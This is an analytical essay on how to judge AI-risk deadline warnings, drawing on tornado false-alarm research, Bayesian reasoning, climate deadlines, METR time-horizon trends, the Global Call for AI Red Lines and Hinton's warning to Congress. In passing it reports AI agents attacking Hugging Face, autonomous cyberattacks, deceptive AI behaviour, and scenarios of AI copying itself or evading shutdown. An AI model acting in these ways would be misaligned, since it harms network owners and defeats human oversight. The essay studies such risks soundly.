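The weak version of the argument is that people have always feared new technology. The investor Sarah Guo made it on a panel that Roose moderated, saying people once thought trains and electricity would end the world. Victorian doctors did worry that rail travel could drive passengers mad, and several fatal accidents made New Yorkers afraid of overhead wires. But it is hard to find a credible expert who thought either technology would kill everyone.

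Even if Guo's examples were better, they would prove little, because it is just as easy to list dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Confident dismissals have failed too, as when the physicist Ernest Rutherford rejected the idea of useful atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could release it. Anyone arguing from history has to count both false alarms and missed dangers, and nobody seems to have done this.

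Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, makes a much stronger case. He studies industrial economics, and he accepts that superintelligent AI may be possible. His argument has three steps:

1. Nobody has a sound method for dating superintelligence. People who expect it within five or ten years mostly rely on the intuitions of technologists who already agree with them, and such intuitions have not predicted past breakthroughs. Giving a probability distribution doesn't help, because its author still needs reasons for its shape.
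2. Without a date, nobody can tell whether delay would help. It helps only if society will handle AI better later, and he thinks American institutions are getting worse.
3. Earlier warnings sped AI up. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, met its founder at a Singularity Institute event. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later they helped to found OpenAI.

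He concludes that the movement's urgency is "widely assumed but never justified". If he is right about the third step, the warnings helped to create the danger, which is worse than wasting people's time. He expects this to happen again, because he thinks that if campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to the future, it will pay for military research rather than slow anything down.

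The first step of Landau-Taylor's argument has become weaker since he published it in January 2025. Dario Amodei's 2023 forecast about hacking came true within the range he gave, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament a simple rule that extended current trends did at least as well as individual forecasters. But those predictions were about particular abilities, so Landau-Taylor could still be right that nobody can predict when superintelligence will arrive.

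A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who agreed with parts of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objected to the second step of its argument. If AI is really dangerous, he argued, it will probably do some survivable damage first, and slower development gives people more time to learn from that damage. The events of 2026 fit this well. The attack on Hugging Face was serious but survivable, and OpenAI used the pause that followed to isolate its research systems from the internet. A company can fix a particular fault like this even if its country's institutions are in general decline.

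The third step is the hardest to answer, because the warnings helped inspire companies that now lead the field. His forecast about the government has been less accurate so far. States have responded mainly with disclosure laws, and the White House with a voluntary accord. He could reply that Washington is not yet fully convinced.

### What defenders say

Defenders of the movement answer that its critics rarely cite a specific prediction of catastrophe that failed, which is largely true for the recent warnings. The pause letter and the extinction statement gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can show that he was wrong until 2043.

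Critics also tend to treat a proposed rule as a prediction, but someone who thinks a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe may reasonably want to regulate it while expecting no catastrophe. Even so, a proposal that predicts nothing can damage credibility. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed strict duties for developers of models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, including withdrawing any they could not show to be trustworthy. Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could already download, was probably over that threshold. People who had used it without incident had a reason to take the next proposal less seriously.

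A warning that gives no date can't be proved wrong, but it can't improve its author's track record either.

A second reply is that the failed warnings came from people other than those giving the new one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's mistake about nanotechnology in 2000 does not count against Anthropic, which did not exist then. This reply is fair if the speakers reasoned independently, but less so if they learned from one another or shared assumptions, because then one speaker's error is evidence about the others.

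Finally, defenders say that premature warnings will usually come before a real danger. Suppose a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, and someone correctly says so every January. On average, nine uneventful years will pass before the disaster, and a critic would count nine false alarms even though the forecaster gave the right odds every year.

That excuse wears out. If the yearly chance really is 10 per cent, the probability of twenty quiet years in a row is

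0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent

and the probability of thirty is about 4 per cent. After thirty years, a reader should strongly suspect that the forecaster's figure was too high. The excuse also protects only people who said 10 per cent. Someone who announced that the disaster *would* happen this year was wrong the first time.

### How much a bad record changes the odds

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a more exact answer. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real. A warner speaks up 90 per cent of the time when such dangers are real. The warner's *false-alarm rate*, which is how often they also speak up when there is no danger, is 30 per cent. After a warning, the chance that the danger is real is

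(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25 per cent

If the false-alarm rate is 80 per cent instead, the same sum gives only 11 per cent.

| False-alarm rate | Chance after a warning | Chance if the warner stays silent | Share of warnings that prove false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 1.6% | 75% |
| 80% | 11% | 5% | 89% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the warner is equally likely to speak up whether or not the danger is real, so the chance stays at 10 per cent after the warning. A warning would lower it only if the warner spoke up *more* often when there was no danger than when there was, which is possible but odd. A bad record is therefore a reason to ignore the warner and look for other evidence, but not a reason to feel safer than before the warning.

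The warner in the first row is wrong three times out of four, yet each warning should still raise our estimate of the chance of danger to two and a half times what it was. Most of the warnings are false because most possible dangers turn out not to be real, which gives even a fairly careful person many chances to raise a false alarm.

This also means that nobody can work out a person's false-alarm rate from a list of failed warnings without knowing how often that person saw no danger and kept quiet. Someone who gave a false warning in three out of twenty uneventful years has a rate of 15 per cent, while someone who gave one in each of only three such years has a rate of 100 per cent. Lists of well-known warnings, including the one in the previous section, leave out the quiet years.

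Several people giving the same warning may be much stronger evidence than one, but only if they reached it separately. If a second warner with a 30 per cent false-alarm rate independently agrees with the first, the chance that the warning is right rises from 25 to 50 per cent, but it stays at 25 if the second is only repeating the first. Defenders of the AI warnings can therefore set aside past false alarms only if the people warning today are independent of those who were wrong. If they share the same arguments, a letter with thousands of signatures may contain only a few separate judgements.

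### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

A reader who has arrived at a probability still has to decide what to do. Let *p* be the chance that the deadline is real. Acting costs *C*, missing a real deadline loses *L*, and acting on a false alarm costs a further *K* in credibility, because people will be slower to respond next time. If acting in time prevents the whole loss, the expected cost of acting is *C* + (1 − *p*)*K*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *pL*. Acting is better when

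*p* > (*C* + *K*) / (*L* + *K*)

Suppose acting on a warning loses 1 unit of value and missing a real deadline loses 20. If false alarms do no harm to credibility, acting is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the warning is right, is above 5 per cent. If each false alarm loses a further 5 units through damaged credibility, the threshold rises to 24 per cent.

With the higher threshold, the decision depends on the warner's record. The reader should act on a warning from the more careful warner, which raises the estimate to 25 per cent, but not on one from the other, which raises it only to 11. With the lower threshold, the record makes no difference, because the reader's starting estimate of 10 per cent was already enough to justify acting. People may therefore argue about whether to trust a warner when the answer should not affect their decision.

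The measure may also fail. If it has only an even chance of preventing the loss, *L* in the formula falls to 10, and the two thresholds rise to 10 and 40 per cent. A vague call to "do something" therefore needs a much higher probability of loss to justify it than a call for a measure known to work.

Of the four quantities, *C* is the easiest to estimate. OpenAI, for example, could estimate how much computing power its extra monitoring would need. People can put a range on *p*, though it may be wide. They can roughly estimate *L* for a cyberattack on hospitals, but there is no agreed way to do so for human extinction, and anyone who assumes a large enough *L* can justify almost any measure. A company and the public can also agree on *p* and still disagree about what to do, because the company pays most of the cost of delaying its own model while the public would bear most of the loss.

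*K* looks like the vaguest of the four. It is also the one the cry-wolf argument depends on, and researchers have tried to measure something close to it.

### Evidence from tornado warnings

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. Researchers call this share the false-alarm *ratio*, which corresponds to the last column of the table above. The ratio varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people respond less to warnings where it is higher.

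Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for other differences. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were between 12 and 29 per cent higher and injuries between 14 and 32 per cent higher. The false-alarm ratio affected casualties about as much as how early the warning came. They concluded that forecasters could not save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

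The study counts casualties, so it can't show what people did when they heard a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked 804 people what they had done. They interviewed them by telephone between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks of one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have protected themselves. The estimated odds of taking any action were about 18 per cent lower where the ratio was ten percentage points higher.

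These people did not seem to know that they had heard many false alarms. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though the actual false alarm ratio in most of the areas was above 50 per cent. People's estimates of how common false alarms were did not predict whether they took shelter. Residents may pick up on false alarms without being able to report them, or counties with high ratios may differ in some other way that the researchers did not measure. Trainor and colleagues urge considerable caution about the result, and only 11 per cent of the households they tried to reach took part.

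A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It used four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States in the summer of 2016. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. Respondents put the ratio at 39 per cent on average, and those who gave higher estimates were slightly more likely to say they had acted. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 per cent said they would second-guess them. Many also reported feeling relieved when no tornado came.

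This is weaker evidence against the cry-wolf effect than the size of the survey suggests. The average false-alarm ratio in the respondents' counties was about 87 per cent, and for about 30 per cent of respondents every local warning in the previous five years had been false. If nearly everyone has heard mostly false alarms, it is hard to tell what difference a few more would make. People's statements about how they would behave after a false alarm are also less reliable than reports of what they did.

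Other research is just as divided. PreventionWeb reports that in an experiment by University of Washington psychologists, false alarms contributed to people ignoring weather warnings. But Lim and colleagues cite a study by LeClerc and Joslyn in which lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly affect whether people complied with winter weather warnings.

Forecasters have still taken seriously the risk that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. Almost 80 per cent of tornado warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false at the time of the deadly tornadoes of 2011. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes James Spann, a forecaster, as having no doubt that the false alarms led to deaths. Since 2012 the US National Weather Service has issued fewer false alarms, but it has also missed more tornadoes and given people less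 time to take shelter.

False alarms seem to do less harm when people are told the reasons for a warning. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally do not make people less likely to respond, as long as they understand the basis for the warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective at prompting early action over time, but that openness from the agencies can reduce scepticism.

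According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people stop complying with volcano alerts fastest when they take each one as a yes-or-no prediction that then fails. Someone who gives an AI deadline with a probability, and explains where it comes from, should therefore lose less credibility if nothing happens. Authorities in the Caribbean evacuated the area around the La Soufrière volcano in 1976, and later reviewers judged the decision justified even though no catastrophe followed. Failures to warn before eruptions at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 brought lasting criticism.

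These studies also allow a rough check on *K*. A false alarm does harm by weakening the response to a later danger that is real. If *q* is the chance of such a danger and *d* is the share of the later protection that people lose, then

*K* = *q* × *d* × *L*

With *L* at 20, a *K* of 5 would require *q* × *d* to be 25 per cent. Given an even chance of another danger, a single false alarm would have to destroy half of the later protection. Nothing in the tornado research suggests an effect that large. Even Simmons and Sutter's highest estimate, 29 per cent more deaths, is for places where the false-alarm ratio stayed higher, which takes many false alarms. If one false alarm removes a tenth of the later protection, *K* is 1, and the threshold for acting falls from 24 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. The reader who started at 10 per cent should then act, whatever the warner's record.

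The comparison with tornadoes may understate the harm of a false alarm. Sheltering in a cellar takes half an hour, and the same household gets another warning within months. A legislator who spends years and much of their influence on an AI law that later looks unnecessary may never try again. *K* could be much larger than 1 for public measures that take this much effort, and may be close to zero for measures that people can quietly reverse.

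### Deadlines in climate politics

Climate campaigners have been setting deadlines for longer than AI campaigners have, so their deadlines have had more time to expire. In June 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in Nature, "Three years to safeguard our climate". They wrote that if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level, the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) returned to the essay when the three years were up and asked what people were supposed to do now.

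The best-known deadline came a year later, in 2018, when the climate panel IPCC published a report on warming of 1.5°C and campaigners took from it that the world had twelve years left. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, objected to this use of the report. They wanted the IPCC to take responsibility and publicly challenge the deadline. If other people turn a cautious estimate into a deadline, the experts who made the estimate lose credibility when the deadline passes, so they have a reason to speak up early. Newspapers created the same problem for Daniel Kokotajlo when they turned his AI scenario into a firm prediction.

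Mike Hulme, one of Asayama's co-authors, has collected climate deadlines of 2016, 2020, 2036 and 2050. His *Deadline-ism* compares them to religious prophecies of the end of the world, which preachers use to rouse the faithful and frighten everyone else into repenting. He told Grist that when people pass a limit they were taught to fear, some will feel that the game is over and become cynical or lose focus. In the fable the villagers stop believing the boy, whereas Hulme is worried about people who fully believe a deadline and give up once it has passed.

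The Bennett School of Public Policy (2021) adds that deadlines encourage politicians to declare emergencies, which can lead to coercive language, shallow deliberation and the suspension of normal government. Readers of the April 2022 LessWrong post similarly feared hasty bans on AI.

Landau-Taylor also makes the religious comparison. He writes that the Apostles were careful not to date Christ's return and Marx was careful not to date the end of capitalism, but their followers expected to see these events themselves. He thinks the same has happened in AI, where the leading thinkers are less attached to early dates than the people who quote them. He concedes that such patterns have no direct bearing on whether a particular prediction is true.

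Some climate deadlines may be better than their critics say. Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, call the twelve-year deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right". The Nature essay gave 2020 as the last useful date for meeting the Paris goals, so the lack of a disaster by the end of that year did not refute it.

Climate is a poor guide to AI when a missed deadline can't be replaced with a later one. Warming does more damage the further it goes, so acting a year late is worse than acting on time but still well worth doing. Campaigners can therefore set a new deadline after the old one expires and be right both times. Some chances to make AI safe can also be taken late, including most chances to pass a law. Others end on a particular day, such as when a developer releases a dangerous model that anyone can copy.

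### Predictions that leave nobody to score them

Critics who point out that every past forecast of human extinction was wrong are describing the only record anyone could see. The record would look the same however dangerous the world was, because if a forecast had come true, nobody would be here to write it down.

It does not follow that survival tells us nothing. Imagine a thousand worlds in which some technology has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, and another thousand in which the chance is 1 per cent. About 100 of the first group survive and about 990 of the second. People in all the surviving worlds look back on the same unbroken record of failed predictions, but most of them live in the safer group. Someone who started out undecided between the two could reasonably put the chance of being in the dangerous group at

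100 / (100 + 990) ≈ 9 per cent

Philosophers disagree about whether surviving a predicted extinction is evidence against the forecaster, because nobody would have been alive to observe the extinction. If it is evidence, it counts heavily against a forecaster who was almost certain, and hardly at all against one who gave extinction a 1 per cent chance.

In any case, the problem affects only predictions that everyone will die. If a warning says that Congress will be unable to act after a certain date, or that AI will be able to break into secure computers by a certain date, people will be alive to check. Most forecasts of extinction also depend on earlier steps that people would survive to observe. For example, readers could tell that Yudkowsky's forecast had failed because nobody had built the nanotechnological weapons he feared in 2000, and not only because they were still alive.

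A reader can ask anyone who predicts extinction what signs to expect a year or two beforehand. A forecaster who names a capability or a type of accident can build up a record before the predicted date of extinction. Some will answer that there may be no sign, because the first AI able to kill everyone might hide what it can do. That could be true, but then the forecaster's record isn't evidence for either side, and the reader has to judge the argument itself.

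## Judging the deadlines now running

Three warnings about time are still open in December 2026. A campaign asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of the year. Geoffrey Hinton told American lawmakers in September that they had about a year. A third claim is that politicians' interest in AI risk will soon pass. The past cases suggest six questions to ask about each of them:

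1. What exactly closes? Musk named no action that people would lose the chance to take, so nobody can score his comment as a window claim.
2. What measured evidence supports the date? Yudkowsky had almost none in 2000. Anthropic had test scores, and its timing was much better.
3. How long does the measure take? Anthropic seems to have left this out when it chose April 2026.
4. What did the speaker say before?
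5. Is the action still good if the date is wrong? Building a superhuman AI by 2010 was not.
6. What observation would show the date to be wrong?

### What the dates now rest on

The second question has become easier to answer since 2000, because people who predict dates for AI can now extend a trend line on a chart.

The best-known chart comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Later figures were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in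 March 2026.

METR corrected these numbers in March, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also warns that its tasks are too short to measure the newest models well, and that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. An employer also could not leave a model unsupervised on work that it fails half the time.

The measured speed of the trend depends on the starting date. In METR's January table, the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024, but about every 196 days from 2019. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are close to four months. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, reaching a working month of 167 hours would take log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings.

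| Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 |
| 4 months | About May 2027 |
| 196 days | January 2028 |

The earliest and latest answers are a year apart, which is as long as the whole period Hinton gave Congress. None of them shows when a model that can do a month's work would escape human control, and any prediction of that still depends on argument, as it did in 2000.

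AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own research is done by AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervise the work and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. People had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

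An outside test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), was less favorable. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

If AI were already speeding up AI research dramatically, the companies' overall progress should be noticeably faster. Anthropic looked at its own pace of progress and found no sustained doubling. This is compatible with Claude writing most of the code, because researchers may now spend most of their time choosing experiments or waiting for computing power. But it is evidence against using the share of code written by AI to measure how fast the danger is approaching.

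The expert panel whose median date for AGI is 2050 appears to disagree completely with the people extending METR's line, partly because of how AGI was defined. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. A model could be dangerous long before it met that standard, as the hacking cases of 2025 and 2026 showed. The panel's late dates are therefore a better reason to doubt claims about superintelligence than to doubt claims about particular dangers.

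### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A *red line* is a use or behaviour of AI that governments would forbid outright, such as letting an AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or building systems that copy themselves without permission. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September 2025 according to the OECD, urges governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026 and to make the agreement "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. The campaign does not endorse any particular list of prohibitions.

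The call for AI red lines combines a target date, December 2026 for an agreement, with a claim that governments must act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes", because waiting could leave less room for it "both technically and politically". The organisers support this claim with companies' own ratings of the biological risk from their models, examples of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and a forecast Google DeepMind published in 2024. Experts in that forecast thought AI might be able to copy itself and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median date of 2027. The forecast is a reasonable basis for worrying about self-copying systems in the next few years, but it doesn't explain why December 2026 matters for the other red lines.

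The campaign's timetable was extremely short, allowing fifteen months for negotiation, ratification and enforcement together. The organisers list treaties that rivals agreed on, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to show that red lines are feasible. But that treaty took effect in 1970, two years after governments had finished negotiating it.

One of the Call's own examples, a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, shows how slow the work can be. António Guterres also wanted this ban by 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), a UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but the conference did not agree to start them. Max Tegmark, another signatory of the Call,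 complained that states were content to talk "for the 14th year".

The organisers had also described two less ambitious outcomes for the end of 2026. In one, the UN General Assembly would take up a resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations. In the other, ministers from a group of willing states would launch treaty negotiations. A search to early December found no ministerial statement launching such negotiations.

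The General Assembly will probably pass a resolution on AI, but it should not count. On 25 November the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the EU objected to it. The full Assembly will consider it in December, according to the Russian news site CNews. The draft is about the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, sharing technology with poorer countries and preventing a few companies from monopolising it. Nothing in the reports suggests that it welcomes red lines or invites negotiations on them.

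The target can be scored on 31 December 2026, and governments will almost certainly have missed it. A fair date for judging the window claim would be 31 December 2028, since the weapons talks should also have finished by then. The claim will have been premature if, by that date, governments that include the United States or China have opened formal negotiations on enforceable limits. It will have proved right if governments that supported limits in 2026 have given up on them, or if an AI system has crossed a line in a way that no treaty could reverse, such as by spreading copies of itself that nobody can remove. If none of these has happened, the claim will remain unproven.

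"Premature" looks more likely. An agreement was already very hard to reach in 2025, so missing the date shows little about whether reaching one has become harder. At the Security Council in September, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI while China's called for limits, but the administration behind the American position leaves office in January 2029. The self-copying line is the exception, because a treaty signed in 2028 could easily come after the forecast date.

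The request is reasonable even if the date is wrong, because most of the proposed prohibitions would still be worth having in 2029 or 2032. The main risk in hurrying is that diplomats might write poorly chosen limits into a treaty that takes years to amend.

### Hinton's "maybe a year"

Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September 2026, with Hinton, Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra as speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) takes the quotation from NBC News. Some headlines, such as Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*, turned his remark about how long Congress had to act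 into one about how long humanity had to control AI.

Hinton's reasons were that many researchers now expect superintelligence in "only a few years", rather than the decades they used to predict, and that AI has begun to design better AI. He gave no probability and did not explain how he got from a few years to a one-year deadline. One year makes sense if "a few" means three and a law takes two years to pass and take effect, but other dates he has mentioned lead to very different deadlines.

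| When superintelligence might arrive | Danger date | Latest start for a two-year law |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months from November 2026 | May 2028 | May 2026 |
| 3 years from September 2026 | September 2029 | September 2027 |
| 10 years from November 2026 | November 2036 | November 2034 |

The first and last rows come from remarks Hinton made in November. He said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than us within ten years, and was terrified to hear Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, say that it might happen in eighteen months. Digi24's *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE*, citing The Telegraph, and Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) report the remarks. Congress has until 2034 to start a law that takes two years if ten years is right, but if Christiano's date is right, it was already too late when Hinton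 spoke.

Hinton's dates have also moved. In 2023 he gave 5 to 20 years and rejected a pause, but in September 2026 he told reporters, "We need to slow down." Changing his mind is reasonable when systems improve this fast. However, he attributes the shorter dates to other researchers, so his warning adds less to theirs than an independent estimate would.

The warning is that Congress has "not much more than a year" to put meaningful safeguards in place, which a scorer can extend to 31 December 2027. The warning will have been borne out if, by then, a developer or a government testing institute has reported AI systems that it cannot shut down or that build their own successors without human direction. It will have been premature if neither has happened and Congress can still pass rules that developers are able to follow.

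The second outcome is more likely. OpenAI is among the companies most optimistic about automating research, and its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, after Hinton's year ends. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, under supervision. Those figures could change quickly, so it would be reasonable to give Hinton's warning a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right.

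Hinton's three-year warning is better as advice about when to start than as a forecast. He wants developers to satisfy an independent body that a model is safe before they release it, much as drug companies must, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir* (2026). That requirement would be useful in 2028 or in 2036. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would also be useful at either date. It would require developers to keep the technical means to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Sanders's bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on 3 September, would do far more harm if the fear behind it proved mistaken.

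### A brief period of attention

In mid-2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed that recent models had made politicians willing to listen to warnings about AI, but only briefly. Its author works for one of the organisations behind the Red Lines call, so the post and the call are not independent warnings.

The claim has no date, and "brief" could mean a month or two years. It also rests on impressions of politicians rather than a measured trend. Anyone scoring it has to add a test and a date, and say that they did so. A reasonable test is whether senior politicians have largely stopped discussing severe AI risks by 30 June 2027, about a year after the claim.

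So far the attention has lasted. Semafor reported in September that support was growing behind the scenes for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) described AI as "everywhere" during the UN's week of leaders' speeches that month. On 13 November, EU leaders held their first dedicated discussion of AI, in Dublin. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, spoke there about building European AI, and Hinton about the dangers of AI. The leaders plan to return to the subject on 5 February 2027.

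New incidents explain much of this. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* links the interest in Congress to AI systems' attacks on computer networks. Attention to the new models might therefore have faded, as predicted, if OpenAI's agents had not attacked Hugging Face in July. But anyone warning that attention will disappear has to account for the chance of another accident, and accidents were becoming more frequent.

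Attention has also produced less than the campaigners wanted. In September, Common Dreams collected complaints from journalists that Congress was ignoring the subject. One was appalled that it had held almost no hearings on AI's threats to security, privacy and jobs. A better test will come in January 2027, when a new Congress meets and every unpassed bill lapses. If the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act reintroduce them and committees schedule hearings, the window is open. If the bills disappear and the EU's leaders spend their February meeting entirely on competitiveness, the claim will look much stronger.

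The warning looks premature for now. Acting on it is still sensible where that takes little effort, such as briefing an interested minister. But it is a poor reason to rush a complicated law through in one session, because the evidence since June suggests there will be another chance.

### The requests for more time

Some people now ask companies to delay the date when AI becomes dangerous, instead of asking governments to be ready by then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked for "an extra year or two". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

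The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* had made a similar request in July. In it, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies called on the United States to support an international effort to slow frontier development so that governments and researchers could put stronger safeguards in place, according to TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development*.

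A delay enters the formula for the last useful date directly:

last useful date = danger date + delay − the time the measure needs

If the danger is due in September 2029 and a law takes two years, work on the law has to start by September 2027. The extra year or two Amodei asks for would move that to September 2028 or 2029. A delay moves the start date by the same amount whenever the danger is due, so his request depends less on an accurate forecast than a deadline does. People who think the danger is decades away can still object that a delay would also postpone the benefits of AI, and that nobody would use the extra time well.

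The request also has a deadline, because companies have to slow down before the danger arrives. A delay lasts only if competitors join in, and TechRepublic considers a pause highly unlikely in the near term. A government counting on an extra year should therefore plan as if it will not get one.

### Acting under a doubtful deadline

Readers can use the decision threshold in the previous section to judge whether a single measure is worth taking. Governments usually have several measures to choose from, and the same doubtful deadline can justify one but not another.

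Suppose a government in December 2026 sees a 30 per cent chance that a serious danger will arrive at the end of 2028 and a 70 per cent chance that it will arrive at the end of 2040. The figures here are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on their exact values.

A testing agency takes eighteen months to set up, so it has to be under way by the end of June 2027 to be ready for the early date. It costs 1 unit and prevents 5 units of harm whenever the danger comes. If the government waits a year, it loses that protection in the early case, which is worth

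0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units

Starting the agency should wait only if another year of study would improve it enough to outweigh the harm done by the delay. This is unlikely, since an agency can revise its tests after it opens. The agency is the obvious thing to start now, because it takes a long time to set up and is useful at either date.

Halting the training of new models is different. Say that a halt costs 4 units and prevents 10 units of harm if the danger is due in 2028, but nothing if it is due in 2040, because the companies would have resumed work long before. Ordering one now would prevent 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of harm on average, which is less than it costs. The government can instead spend 0.5 units on passing a law that lets it order a halt later. Let *r* be the chance that clear signs of the danger appear in time if the early date is right. The power to halt is then worth

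0.3 × *r* × (10 − 4) = 1.8*r*

which exceeds 0.5 if *r* is above about 28 per cent. Someone who agrees with Toby Ord that the uncertainty will last until the change is upon us might put *r* lower than that, and would have to choose between an early halt and none.

If a treaty takes five years, starting it is urgent, because the danger could come between 2028 and 2040. If it comes at the end of 2032, for example, negotiators have to start by the end of 2027. Considering only 2028 and 2040 hides this urgency, since the treaty would be too late for the first date and negotiators could wait until 2035 to prepare for the second. The government can begin with the easier early stages, such as working out how inspectors would detect a secret training run, and leave the harder promises until later.

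Committing in stages works only if the trigger for the next stage is clear and the people who would lose from that stage cannot change the trigger. In August 2026, Sanders wrote to remind AI companies of their promises. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause if its models outpaced its safety procedures, and Meta and OpenAI had written in 2025 that they would stop development at a critical level of risk. Sanders argued that this level had been reached. But the companies decided for themselves whether it had been reached, and Anthropic had by then dropped its pledge. TechRepublic points out that someone has to settle what would trigger a pause and who decides. A law can give that decision to an agency and tie it to a published test.

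The government in the example should also publish its 30 per cent estimate and say what would change it. It might promise to halve the figure in June 2028 if AI systems still need people to direct most research at the leading companies, and to double it if a testing institute finds a system that can evade shutdown. Critics could then check the estimate against events, and officials would find it harder to claim later that they had meant something else.
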